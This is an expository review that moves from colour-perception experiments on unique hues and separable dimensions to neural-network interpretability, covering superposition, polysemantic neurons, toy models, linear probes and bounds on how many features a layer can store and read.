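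Bosten and Boehm (2014), in *Empirical evidence for unique hues?*, tested the special status of the four hues more directly. They used hue scaling, in which people look at a colour and estimate the proportion of each basic hue in it. One group used red, yellow, green and blue. Another used teal, purple, orange and lime, which are mixtures according to Hering's theory. If people see red and yellow in orange but no orange in red, the second group should have found the task unnatural and given poorer results. But the two groups gave largely equivalent results. In a second experiment, adding intermediate colour terms to the instructions significantly changed which hues people picked as unique.

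Scaling could work with either set of names because the four hues in each set are spread around the colour circle. Any other hue falls between two neighbours, and a person can report how close it is to each. That people can describe a colour as proportions of the named hues therefore does not show that the colour contains those hues in those proportions.

Malkoc, Kay and Webster (2005), in *Variations in normal color vision. IV. Binary hues and hue scaling*, found that people differed from one another about as much in their choices of supposedly pure hues as in their choices of mixed ones. A person's choices for the pure hues also poorly predicted their choices for the mixtures. This counts against the idea that people judge orange by balancing its redness against its yellowness, since someone with an unusual pure red or yellow should then tend to choose an unusual orange. Bosten and Lawrance-Owen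 (2014), in *No difference in variability of unique hue selections and binary hue selections*, repeated the comparison with 50 people and again found no difference in variability.

Several findings also suggest that unique hues are less fixed than their name implies. In *Variation of Saturation Across Hue Affects Unique and Typical Hue Choices*, people's choices shifted towards nearby hues that the experimenters had made more vivid. *Color discrimination repetition distorts color representations* measured unique hues before and after people practised telling similar colours apart. Unique yellow moved towards the practised colour in one group, and unique blue did so in another.

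Other evidence favours Hering. *Unique hue judgment in different languages* found that Korean and English speakers identify similar unique hues, although their languages divide up colours differently. *Red yellow green and blue are not particularly colorful* (Witzel and colleagues, 2019) describes research by Kuehni and colleagues in which people judged the unique hues to differ more from one another than the intermediate hues did.

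In the Korean and English comparison, people still had to judge unique hues. Logvinenko and Geithner, in *Unique hues as revealed by unique-hue selecting versus partial hue-matching*, compared such judgments with a method that avoids naming. When they asked 173 inexperienced observers to select every coloured paper with a unique hue, only 55 chose exactly four, and the others chose anywhere from none to nine. Logvinenko and Geithner attribute this variation to the ambiguity of the question. In their alternative, partial hue-matching, observers judge whether two colours have some hue in common, as orange and yellow might. The pattern of answers generally supported four hues. This is the best evidence here that four hues have a special place in how colours resemble one another, because the instructions do not name them. It cannot show whether that place is innate or learned, or that seeing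 orange involves two separate sensations.

### Integral and separable dimensions

Psychologists can also ask whether a person is able to use one quality while ignoring another. Wendell Garner and Gary Felfoldy did this in 1970 by timing people as they sorted decks of cards into two piles. In one experiment each card carried a patch of colour, and the patches differed in lightness, in saturation (how vivid the colour was) or in both. The table describes sorting by lightness, with the control deck as the baseline:

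| Deck | What varies | Integral dimensions | Separable dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Lightness only | Baseline | Baseline |
| Correlated | Lightness and saturation together, so that each predicts the other | Faster | About the same |
| Orthogonal | Lightness and saturation independently, in all four combinations | Slower | About the same |

Garner called two dimensions integral if people sorted faster when the dimensions varied together and slower when they varied independently. He called them separable if neither happened. The lightness and saturation of a single patch behaved as integral, while the size of a circle and the angle of a line drawn across it behaved as separable.

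The slower sorting of the orthogonal deck is more informative than the faster sorting of the correlated deck. People could sort the correlated deck faster by switching to whichever dimension was easier to judge, without combining the two. Saturation is useless for sorting the orthogonal deck, so a delay suggests that people cannot fully ignore it. According to James's law of varying concomitants, a quality stands out when the qualities that accompany it vary, but here that variation slowed people down. This result is compatible with the law because the sorters already knew which quality to look for and had to judge it quickly.

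Garner and Felfoldy also varied lightness on one patch and saturation on another, and the interference largely disappeared. Lightness and saturation are therefore not always integral, and whether people can attend to one without the other depends on how the two are displayed.

Sorting times show how well people can attend selectively to the dimensions an experimenter has chosen. Separable dimensions need not be elementary, because people may be able to ignore a line's angle even if judging it involves several simpler judgments. Integral dimensions may be the wrong ones to test, since people who struggle to separate lightness from saturation might find some combination of the two easier to judge. To check this, an experimenter could rotate the axes, for instance by asking people to sort light, vivid colours from dark, dull ones. If lightness and saturation were the natural units, sorting along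 the original axes should produce less interference than sorting along the rotated ones.

### Separating perception from decision

A person might also sort slowly because saturation affects their choice of pile, even though it doesn't affect how they perceive lightness. Gregory Ashby and James Townsend addressed this problem in 1986 with general recognition theory, a mathematical account of how people identify objects that vary in more than one way.

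Suppose that a listener hears tones that are low or high in pitch and soft or loud, and has to say which of the four combinations each one is. According to the theory, each presentation produces a perceived pitch x and a perceived loudness y, which vary randomly from trial to trial. The listener divides the plane of possible values into four regions, one for each answer. This allows three distinct kinds of independence:

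- **Perceptual independence** concerns repeated presentations of one tone. It holds if the random variation in x is unrelated to the variation in y, so that their joint probability is f(x, y) = f(x)f(y).
- **Perceptual separability** compares different tones. It holds for pitch if the distribution of x for a low tone is the same whether the tone is soft or loud, and likewise for a high tone.
- **Decisional separability** concerns the listener's rule. It holds for pitch if the value of x at which the listener starts to answer "high" does not depend on y.

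If perceptual and decisional separability both hold, the listener will judge pitch equally accurately for soft and loud tones. If the accuracies differ, at least one of the two fails. Equal accuracies are some evidence for both, but not proof, because an effect on perception and an effect on the decision could cancel each other.

In 2013 Noah Silbert and Robin Thomas proved that identification data often cannot show which of them has failed. Their result applies to the usual version of the theory, in which the random variation is Gaussian and straight lines divide the regions. Suppose, for example, that perceived pitch, x, averages −1 for low tones and 1 for high ones, and perceived loudness, y, averages −1 for soft tones and 1 for loud ones. Each varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, so perception is both independent and separable. But the listener answers "high" whenever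 x + 0.5y is greater than zero, so loudness affects the decision about pitch. The listener will mistake a low tone for a high one about 9% of the time when it is soft and about 33% of the time when it is loud.

We can define a new perceived pitch as x′ = x + 0.5y. The listener's rule becomes "answer high if x′ is greater than zero", which ignores loudness and so satisfies decisional separability. But the average of x′ for a low tone is −1.5 when it is soft and −0.5 when it is loud, so perceptual separability fails. Perceptual independence also fails, because random changes in y now change x′ too. The probability of every answer to every tone is exactly the same as before, so no number of additional trials could distinguish the two descriptions.

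An experimenter who assumes decisional separability can therefore always explain this listener's errors as effects of loudness on perceived pitch. The assumption might be reasonable, but identification data alone cannot confirm it. The experimenter could gather more evidence by changing the rewards for different answers while playing the same tones. Suppose the listener then starts to answer "high" whenever x + y is greater than zero. No single redefinition of pitch can make both this rule and the earlier one independent of loudness, so loudness must affect the decision in at least one of the two conditions. This inference holds only if the rewards changed the listener's decisions and not how the listener perceived the tones.

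## Superposition and the other causes of polysemantic neurons

Researchers can record every neuron in a neural network exactly, but the recordings are often hard to interpret because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) documented this in Pythia, a family of language models, in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They looked for neurons that respond to any of 21 compound terms, such as "prime factors", whose two words mean something different when apart. For each term, they found many neurons that almost perfectly distinguished the pair from either word appearing without the other.

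On a wider range of text, these neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded both to "prime factors" and to "International Coven", which is probably the beginning of "International Covenant". Gurnee and colleagues also found the 20 passages in 10 billion tokens of text that activated this neuron most strongly, and in 16 of them it was responding to German words that begin with "Schönhe". Anyone who saw only those passages would have thought the neuron detected a fragment of German.

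*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the discovery of polysemantic neurons in machine learning to a 2016 study of image networks by Nguyen and colleagues. A year later, Olah and colleagues described a better-known case, a neuron that responded to two types of animal face and to car bodies. A forum post, *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, cites an experiment that gives a rough idea of how common such neurons are. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2, and only 5,203 of them, fewer than 2%, accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activation. The remaining neurons may not all be polysemantic, since some may have a single meaning that GPT-4 failed to describe.

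### Overlap and recovery

The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. Shi and colleagues use a definition by Prieto and colleagues, in which a set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

1. Each feature's direction overlaps with the direction of at least one other feature in the set, so that wᵢ · wⱼ is not zero.
2. A single decoder, meaning one fixed rule for turning activations into strengths, recovers the strength of every feature in the set to a stated accuracy.

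The measure of accuracy is R² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the feature's strength). It equals 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that does only as well as always guessing the feature's average strength.

Features that have only been rotated away from the neuron axes do not meet the first condition, because their directions are still at right angles to one another. A space with m dimensions can contain at most m such directions, so some features must overlap in a layer with more features than dimensions. Meeting the second condition as well is harder, but sparsity helps.

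Suppose a layer has a single neuron and stores two features in opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is present, with strength 1, on a proportion p of inputs, independently of the other. A positive activation means the first feature is present, and a negative one means the second is. The decoder is wrong only when both are present, because they cancel and it outputs zero for both. This happens with probability p² and gives a squared error of 2, so the average error is 2p². If the layer stored only the first feature and the decoder always treated the second as absent, the average error would be p. With p = 0.1, sharing the neuron gives an error of 0.02, while dropping a feature gives 0.1. With p = 0.6, sharing is worse, with an error of 0.72 compared with 0.6.

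### The toy model of Elhage and colleagues

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. They invented the features themselves, so they knew exactly what the network had to store. Their model works in four steps:

1. A random process generates the strengths of d features. Each strength is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1.
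2. The model compresses these strengths into m numbers, where m is smaller than d, by adding up the feature directions: h = Σ fᵢwᵢ.
3. It then estimates each strength by projecting h onto the same direction, adding a constant called a bias, and applying a ReLU: f̂ᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ).
4. The loss is the sum of Iᵢ(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)² over all features and inputs, where Iᵢ is a number that the researchers chose to represent the importance of feature i. Training adjusts the directions and biases to reduce the loss.

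With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the model stored depended on their sparsity. When all the features were active on every input, the model stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the model stored the four most important features as two pairs, with opposite directions within each pair, and dropped the fifth. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the model stored only as many features as it had dimensions, however sparse they were.

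The loss shows why the ReLU matters. Consider only the inputs on which one feature is active, with strength 1. Summed over the choice of active feature i, the loss is

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(|wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · wᵢ + bⱼ)²,

where the second sum covers every inactive feature j. Elhage and colleagues call the two parts feature benefit and interference. The first part falls when the model represents the active feature well. The second consists of false readings for features that are absent. If two directions form an angle of more than 90 degrees, their overlap is negative and the ReLU turns the false reading into zero. Without a ReLU, squaring would make a negative overlap as costly as a positive one. As sparsity increases, inputs with two or more active features become rare compared with those that have only one, so the model loses little by storing features in ways that fail only on combinations.

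Small changes in sparsity or feature importance can abruptly change how a model arranges its features. Elhage and colleagues trained models with two features and one dimension, varying the sparsity and the importance of the second feature relative to the first. Depending on these settings, the model left out the second feature, stored it opposite the first, or stored it alone.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) studies a different toy model, in which each feature's share of the available dimensions can range from zero to one. Shi and colleagues explain that in this model, partial shares are best for features of intermediate importance only if the features' kurtosis exceeds 3, the value for a normal distribution. For a feature whose average is zero, kurtosis is the average fourth power of its strength divided by the square of its average second power. If a feature equals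 +1 or −1 equally often on a proportion p of inputs, and is otherwise zero, its kurtosis is p/p² = 1/p, which exceeds 3 when the feature is active on fewer than a third of inputs. The threshold is specific to this model, but it agrees with the earlier results that rare features are worth packing into shared dimensions.

### Three directions in a plane

Three features in two dimensions show both how well superposition can work and how it fails. Give them directions 120 degrees apart:

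w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

Here 0.87 stands for half the square root of 3, and the overlap between any two directions is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with strength t, the activation is (t, 0), and projecting it onto the three directions gives t, −0.5t and −0.5t. A ReLU with no bias then gives t, 0 and 0, which are exactly the correct strengths for any t.

If the first two features are both active with strength t, each lowers the other's reading by half. The readings are then 0.5t, 0.5t and 0, so the decoder identifies which features are present but underestimates their strengths. A decoder designed for inputs with at most two active features could correct for this. However, if all three are active with strength t, they sum to (0, 0), which is also the activation when no feature is present, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases. If each feature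 is active independently on 1% of inputs, all three occur together about once in a million inputs.

A mathematical bound limits how far any arrangement can avoid overlap. For d directions of length one in m dimensions, with d greater than m, the sum of the squared overlaps is at least

d(d − m)/m.

The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. The bound comes from a square table of all the overlaps, including each direction's overlap of 1 with itself. The table's eigenvalues add up to d, and at most m of them are nonzero because the directions lie in m dimensions. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when m of them equal d/m, giving m(d/m)² = d²/m. Subtracting d for the self-overlaps leaves d(d − m)/m.

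For the pentagon, the bound is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. Each direction is 72 degrees from two others, with an overlap of 0.31, and 144 degrees from the remaining two, with an overlap of −0.81. The squares of these four overlaps add up to 1.5, and five directions give 7.5, so the pentagon has as little total overlap as possible. The other small arrangements also reach their bounds:

| Arrangement | Features (d) | Dimensions (m) | Total squared overlap | Largest positive overlap |
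|---|---|---|---|---|
| One opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 2 | None |
| Three directions at 120° | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | None |
| Two opposite pairs at right angles | 4 | 2 | 4 | None |
| Regular pentagon | 5 | 2 | 7.5 | 0.31 |

The last column helps explain why the toy model stored a fifth feature only at higher sparsity. Four directions in a plane can all be at least 90 degrees apart, so the ReLU removes every false reading when one feature is active. With five directions, at least two must be within 72 degrees of each other, so some false readings are positive. A bias of −0.31 would remove them in the pentagon but would also reduce the reading of an active feature from 1 to 0.69.

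In large layers, the same total overlap is spread over many more pairs of features. With 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the average squared overlap is at least 0.00099, or a typical overlap of about 0.03. One active feature of strength 1 would therefore hardly change the reading of another, but a hundred such features, with overlaps of random sign, would typically shift it by about 0.3.

Elhage and colleagues thought the neat geometric shapes were probably due in part to their particular model, and they found it very unclear which of their results would generalise to real networks.

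### Polysemantic neurons with room to spare

A layer with more features than neurons must have some neurons that respond to more than one feature. But polysemantic neurons also occur in layers with at least as many neurons as features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists rotated features among the causes. Training can also assign unrelated features to the same neuron by chance.

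*Incidental polysemanticity*, a report on work by Victor Lecomte and others, demonstrates this in a network much like the toy model, but with at least as many neurons as features. Training starts from small random weights. A feature's weight on each neuron grows in proportion to its current size, while a penalty on the total activation shrinks every weight by the same amount. If each weight grows by 10% in a step and the penalty then subtracts 0.02, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.53 and a weight of 0.1 becomes 0.09. The gap widens until the feature has only one neuron left, usually the one that happened to start with the largest weight.

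In a layer of m neurons, two features have a 1/m chance of starting with the same best neuron. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, so in a layer of 10,000 neurons we expect about 50 such collisions. In about half of them, the two weights have the same sign, and interference drives at least one feature off the neuron. In the other half, the signs are opposite, so a ReLU can separate the features and nothing pushes them apart. That leaves about 25 polysemantic neurons in a layer with ten times as many neurons as features. Experiments followed the predicted trend. Collisions become unlikely only when the number of neurons is roughly the square of the number of features, or a million in this example.

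Two features that share a neuron in this way technically satisfy both conditions for superposition, since their directions overlap and a decoder can recover them. But the layer has fewer features than dimensions, so the features could all have been at right angles. Finding that some directions overlap is therefore a weaker result than finding that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

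A reader of the report objected that its training data never contained two features at once, so sharing a neuron did no harm. He expected such sharing to decrease greatly, or even disappear, if features occurred together often enough. The reply was that most unrelated features rarely occur together, but that the effect of co-occurrence still needed testing. In a later version of the work, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can also produce accidental sharing.

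Changing a network's initial biases can reduce the number of polysemantic neurons. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found that negative initial biases gave small networks trained on 512 features more neurons with a single meaning. This did not increase the loss, even in networks with fewer neurons than features. A shortage of neurons therefore does not determine how many will be polysemantic.

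A network may also combine two properties because its task requires it. The forum post on polysemanticity gives the example of a small network that multiplies two numbers, x and y. One way to do this with simple neurons is to approximate the two squares in

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4.

A network with four neurons can represent two quantities, x and y, without superposition. But if one of its neurons responds to large values of x + y, that neuron will look polysemantic to a researcher who varies x and y one at a time. We could equally say that the network's features are x + y and x − y, and that the researcher was looking for the wrong features.

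*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) raises the further possibility that a language-model neuron that responds to passages about money and passages about rivers is simply responding to the word "bank". Measures of polysemanticity that compare only the meanings of the passages would count this neuron as responding to two concepts.

### Coherent examples from random directions

Researchers often interpret a neuron by reading the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how misleading this can be. They studied BERT, a language model from Google, using sentences from four sources. Among questions from Quora, one neuron in the last layer responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the same neuron responded most to historical events with dates, and among sentences from novels,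 to people taking things out of bags and pockets.

To find out how often such patterns appear, they showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated one of 25 neurons, others contained the sentences that lay furthest along one of 33 random directions, and 29 sets contained randomly selected sentences. The annotators did not know which sets were randomly selected. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the randomly selected sets.

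Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the way BERT groups similar sentences together. The sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to come from the same group, and so resemble one another. Sentences from different sources occupy different regions of the space, so the top sentences from another source tend to form a different group. Since even a random direction would have coherent sets of top examples, one such set is weak evidence that a neuron represents a single feature, and several are weak evidence that it represents several features in superposition.

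The neurons in this study were coordinates of BERT's final output for a sentence, where training may have done little to align features with the axes. Neurons just after a ReLU might be more interpretable relative to random directions. But according to the forum post, Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that individual neurons in image networks seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons.

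### Mixed selectivity in the cortex

Neuroscientists have a related term, mixed selectivity, for neurons that respond to combinations of task variables, such as which picture an animal has seen and which rule it must apply. Shi and colleagues discuss a 2013 study in which Rigotti and colleagues showed that nonlinear mixing gives a neural population's activity more dimensions, so a simple weighted sum of that activity can make more classifications.

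For example, let x and y each be 0 or 1, and suppose an animal has to tell whether they differ. If one neuron carries x and another carries y, no weighted sum of their activities can separate the two cases with a single threshold. If a third neuron's activity, z, is 1 when x and y are both 1 and 0 otherwise, then x + y − 2z is 1 when x and y differ and 0 when they match. Rigotti and colleagues recorded neurons from the prefrontal cortex, enlarged the population by resampling, and estimated that its activity reached the largest possible number of dimensions. A simulated population in which each neuron carried a single variable did not.

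Orhan and Ma (2015) modeled how accurately the original variables could be recovered from mixed responses. Mixing made recovery less accurate, and in numerical comparisons it reduced accuracy more than halving the strength of the neurons' responses did. A mixture can still be useful for judging a combination of variables, even though it makes the individual variables harder to recover.

Neither result applies directly to superposition. Superposition depends on most features being absent, but in these studies every variable has a value on every trial. Orhan and Ma also considered only unbiased and linear estimators, which exclude the thresholding that removes interference in the toy model.

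### Evidence from trained models

Gurnee and colleagues also found evidence that multiple neurons jointly represent a term. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, they identified three neurons in one layer that responded to "social security" but mostly not to "social" or "security" paired with a different word. Each neuron also responded to many other inputs, sometimes more strongly, but those inputs differed between neurons, and the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination in their data.

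Compound terms are well suited to superposition because only one two-word combination can end at a given token. Two of these features are therefore never active at the same time, so a network can store a great many of them without interference. Gurnee and colleagues also worked out that neurons in an idealised network that detects such terms in superposition should have large input weights and large negative biases. The trained models showed this combination most clearly in roughly the first quarter of their layers.

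A probe may succeed with several neurons even without superposition. For example, a probe for living female soccer players might need three neurons that each have a single meaning, one for being alive, one for being female and one for playing soccer. The comparison with "social" and "security" in other pairs makes this explanation less likely for the compound terms. But the study tested only 21 terms, far fewer than the number of neurons in a layer, so it did not show directly that any layer stores more features than it has neurons.

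The same study found neurons that seem to represent only one property, such as whether a text is in French. Setting one French neuron to zero in the smallest model increased the loss on French text by an average of 8%, with little effect on other languages. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the corresponding increase was only 0.2%. Even these neurons might also respond to some rare property that the researchers did not find.

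Word vectors are an older example. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proved in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016) that, under a simplified model of how people produce text, the vector of a word with several meanings is approximately a sum of one vector for each sense, weighted by how often the word has that sense. The vector for "bank" would then be a sum of a financial direction and a river direction. They recovered the senses by sparse coding, which looks for a set of directions such that each word vector is a combination of only a few of them. This is good evidence that training can add distinct meanings together and that sparsity can help separate them. However, a word vector is the same each time the word occurs, so it combines senses from many texts, whereas an activation in superposition combines several features present in one text.

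Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) looked for signs of superposition in how language models' performance improves with size in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They varied the strength of superposition in a version of the toy model by training it to either shrink the feature vectors or push their lengths towards one. When the model stored only the most common features, its loss depended on how common the omitted ones were. When it stored all the features with overlaps, its loss was inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, m, for a wide range of feature frequencies. The overlap bound would suggest this, because the smallest possible average squared overlap is close to 1/m when features greatly outnumber dimensions.

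They then compared four families of openly available language models. The part of the loss that depends on width, m, fell as 1/m^(0.91 ± 0.04), where the theory predicts 1/m. Doubling the width would therefore reduce this part to about 53% of its previous value, compared with a predicted 50%.

The agreement is fairly close, but it covers only part of each network. Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and examined the language-model head, the final matrix that turns an activation into a score for every possible next token. Since a model may have more than 50,000 tokens and only a few thousand dimensions, some overlap in this matrix is unavoidable. They did not measure the layers in between, where a network would represent properties such as politeness. The prediction also fails in the toy model itself if a few features are far more common than the rest. Shi and colleagues suggest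 a more direct test of whether measured interference predicts how the loss changes with width or feature frequencies.

According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from rotation or accidental sharing. The forum post's author thought that superposition probably causes a substantial part of it. The author had no clear example of a polysemantic neuron in a real model that arose without superposition, and was unsure what demonstrating one would involve. Demonstrating superposition directly would require identifying more features in a layer than it has dimensions, and then recovering the strength of each one accurately with a single decoder.

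## Reading out a feature that is named in advance

A feature is easiest to recover when a researcher can name it and label examples of it. For example, to find the feature "the text is in French", the researcher collects French and English texts, runs them through the network and records an activation for each. There are two common ways to turn these labelled activations into a direction.

### Probes and differences of means

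A linear probe has the form v · h + c, where h is the activation, v is a vector with the same number of coordinates and c is a constant. Training adjusts v and c until the output is as close as possible to the labels, say 1 for French and 0 for English. The difference of means, which requires no training, is the average of the French activations minus the average of the English ones.

The two methods can produce the two vectors from the earlier example. Suppose French has the direction (1, 0) and politeness has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and each is on or off independently of the other. Politeness is then equally common in both groups of texts, so it cancels in the subtraction and leaves (1, 0), the vector for inserting French. A probe that minimises squared error gives (1, −0.75), the vector for reading it.

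Adding the probe's vector to an activation would change both features, since

(1, −0.75) = 1.56 × (1, 0) − 0.94 × (0.6, 0.8).

It would raise French by 1.56 and lower politeness by 0.94. If pushing along a probe's vector doesn't change the output as expected, the network may not use the feature, or the researcher may have pushed in the wrong direction.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that the vector a feature adds to the activation can be almost at right angles to the vector that reads it. In a simplified version of their construction, c₁, c₂, …, a and b are vectors of length one, all at right angles to each other. Feature i adds cᵢ + 3a to the activation, and its reader uses cᵢ + 3b. Every reading is exact, because the dot product of cᵢ with itself is 1 and the other dot products involved are zero. Yet the vector a feature adds has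 a cosine of only 0.1 with the vector that reads it, while the vectors added by any two different features have a cosine of 0.9. With vectors that are only nearly at right angles, the construction also works for more features than dimensions. It depends on long vectors, because if the added and reading vectors both have a length close to one, they must nearly coincide for the readings to be accurate.

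The difference of means is less reliable when features tend to occur together. If 90% of the French texts are polite but only 10% of the English ones are, the subtraction gives (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.48, 0.64), which mixes French with politeness. A researcher who has labels for both properties can correct this by using least squares to predict the activations from the labels, the reverse of what a probe does. This returns (1, 0) for French and (0.6, 0.8) for politeness. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) recommends this approach in general, but uses simple averages where the properties are independent.

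Both methods fail if the two groups have the same average activation. Makelov and his co-authors cite a proof by Belrose and colleagues that, with unlimited data, the best logistic probe then does no better than a constant guess. The network may still represent the property. Suppose an Othello network adds a vector u for a disc belonging to the player about to move, and −u for an opponent's disc. A black disc then adds u on black's turns and −u on white's, and a white disc does the reverse, so both average to about zero. This could help explain why the linear probes for colour did so much worse than the probes for ownership.

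### Signal, interference and residual

Shi and colleagues split the output of a linear reader for feature i, leaving out any constant, into three parts:

vᵢ · h = (vᵢ · wᵢ)fᵢ + Σ (vᵢ · wⱼ)fⱼ + vᵢ · ξ,

where the sum covers every feature j other than i, and ξ is whatever part of the activation no feature explains. The first part is the signal, the second is interference from other active features, and the third is the residual. Ideally vᵢ · wᵢ would be 1 and every other overlap would be zero. No set of readers can achieve this for all the features at once when they outnumber the dimensions, so a linear reader often has to accept some interference to keep its signal.

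The smallest case is the pair of on/off features that share one neuron, with h = f₁ − f₂ and no residual. Each is active with probability p, independently of the other, so its variance is p(1 − p). A linear reader for the first feature outputs vh + c, in which vf₁ is the signal and −vf₂ the interference. With the best choice of c, its average squared error is

((1 − v)² + v²) p(1 − p).

Setting v to 1 keeps the whole signal but also all the interference, and setting it to 0 removes both. The error is smallest at v = ½, where it equals half the variance, so the best linear reader has an R² of ½ no matter how rare the features are.

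A ReLU reader, as before, is wrong only when both features are active, which gives it an average squared error of p². Its score is therefore

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.05 this gives 1 − 0.05/0.95, or about 0.947. The table shows what both readers do on 10,000 typical inputs, where the best linear reader is 0.05 + 0.5h:

| Active features | Inputs | h | True f₁ | Linear reading | ReLU reading |
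|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9,025 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 475 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Second only | 475 | −1 | 0 | −0.45 | 0 |
| Both | 25 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |

A weak linear probe therefore does not show that a feature is absent. Here the linear reader estimates the first feature's value poorly, but treating the feature as present whenever the reading is above 0.3 gives the wrong answer on only 25 of the 10,000 inputs. For an on/off property, the accuracy of such yes-or-no answers is worth checking before concluding anything from a low R².

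### How many dimensions a reader needs

Elhage and colleagues wrote that linear representations make features "linearly accessible". Garg and colleagues treat linear representation and linear access as separate claims, because an activation can be a linear sum of features even when no linear map can recover them all.

They ask how many dimensions a layer needs if one fixed linear map is to read all of its d features. The map must have an error below ε on every input with at most k active features, whose strengths can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Up to constant factors that depend on ε, Garg and colleagues prove that:

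- k² log d dimensions are enough, if the feature directions are well chosen.
- (k²/log k) log(d/k) dimensions are necessary, however cleverly someone chooses the feature directions and the readers.

The second result requires ε to be greater than √5 × k^(3/2)/√d. Shi and colleagues state the result for a fixed ε below ½, with d large and k at least 2 and at most on the order of log d.

The square comes from the worst case, in which all k active features push a reading the same way. To keep the total error below ε, each overlap has to be below ε/k. Random directions in m dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√m, so m has to grow roughly as (k/ε)². For 100,000 features and an error below 0.5, about 18,400 dimensions are provably enough when ten features are active, and about 73,700 when twenty are.

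The proof of the lower bound starts with a table of each reader's overlap with each feature. In a layer with m dimensions, this table has rank at most m. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that a table with ones on its diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If m is too small, every sufficiently large group of features must therefore include a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. A counting argument then shows that at least 2k features each interfere with the same reader by more than ε/k. The interference from at least k of them has the same sign, so an input with those k active produces an error above ε.

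The bound still holds when a constant and a ReLU are added to each reader, and it also holds for detecting whether on/off features are present. It applies to readers that must work on every permitted input. The ReLU reader for the two features on one line fails when both are active, but its average error is low because that input is rare.

Most combinations are much easier than the worst one. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, considers a fixed set of k active features and draws the feature directions at random. The reader simply projects the activation onto each direction. Without noise, all the readings have an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

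m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2d/δ).

For the earlier example with ten active features and a 1% chance of failure, this gives about 1,350 dimensions instead of 18,400. Doubling the number of active features to twenty doubles the required dimensions instead of quadrupling them, because interference terms with random signs partly cancel.

Vompa checked the theory with 40,000 simulated trials for each combination of settings, using up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions. As failures became rarer, their frequency approached the value predicted by a normal approximation. The simulations used random directions, which training may not produce. For example, training may give "Christmas" and "December" similar directions, which helps a reader when the two occur together but could cause errors on a text about Christmas in July.

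A nonlinear method can do well even in the worst case. One such method is basis pursuit, which comes from compressed sensing, the mathematical study of recovering sparse lists of numbers from few measurements. Among all the lists of feature strengths that reproduce the activation exactly, basis pursuit finds the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. Suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (0.6, 0.8). Strengths of 0.6, 0.8 and 0 reproduce it with a sum of 1.4, while strengths of 0, 0 and 1 reproduce it with a sum of 1. Basis pursuit returns the second list, correctly identifying a single active feature. Projecting the activation onto the three directions would instead give 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

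With suitable directions, basis pursuit recovers every input with at most k active features from about k log(d/k) dimensions, up to a constant factor. Doubling k then roughly doubles the width needed, where one linear map would need nearly four times the width. The guarantee has several conditions:

- The method must know the directions of all d features, not just the one of interest.
- Every combination of a few directions must keep roughly the length it would have if they were at right angles. Suitable random directions have this property, known as restricted isometry. The three directions at 120 degrees do not, since they can add up to zero.
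- The activation must be an exact sum of the features. With a small amount of noise, recovery is approximate.

A researcher with labels only for French cannot use basis pursuit, because it also requires the directions of the other features, which those labels do not supply. However, Vompa cites a proof that transformers themselves can carry out iterative sparse decoding, so a model could in principle use features that no linear probe reads well. The proof does not establish whether trained models do this.

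None of these bounds predicts how well a probe for one particular feature will work. A layer could use one dimension only for French while all other features share the remaining dimensions, and a probe for French would then work perfectly.

### When a probe succeeds for the wrong reason

A probe can also score well without detecting the property it is named for. If 90% of the French texts and 10% of the English ones are polite, a "French" probe that detects only politeness will label 90% of the texts correctly. If the researcher balances the data, with equal numbers of polite French, impolite French, polite English and impolite English texts, that probe's accuracy falls to 50%. Garner and Felfoldy's orthogonal deck balanced lightness and saturation in the same way. If there are too few impolite French texts to train on, the researcher can at least test the trained probe on the ones available.

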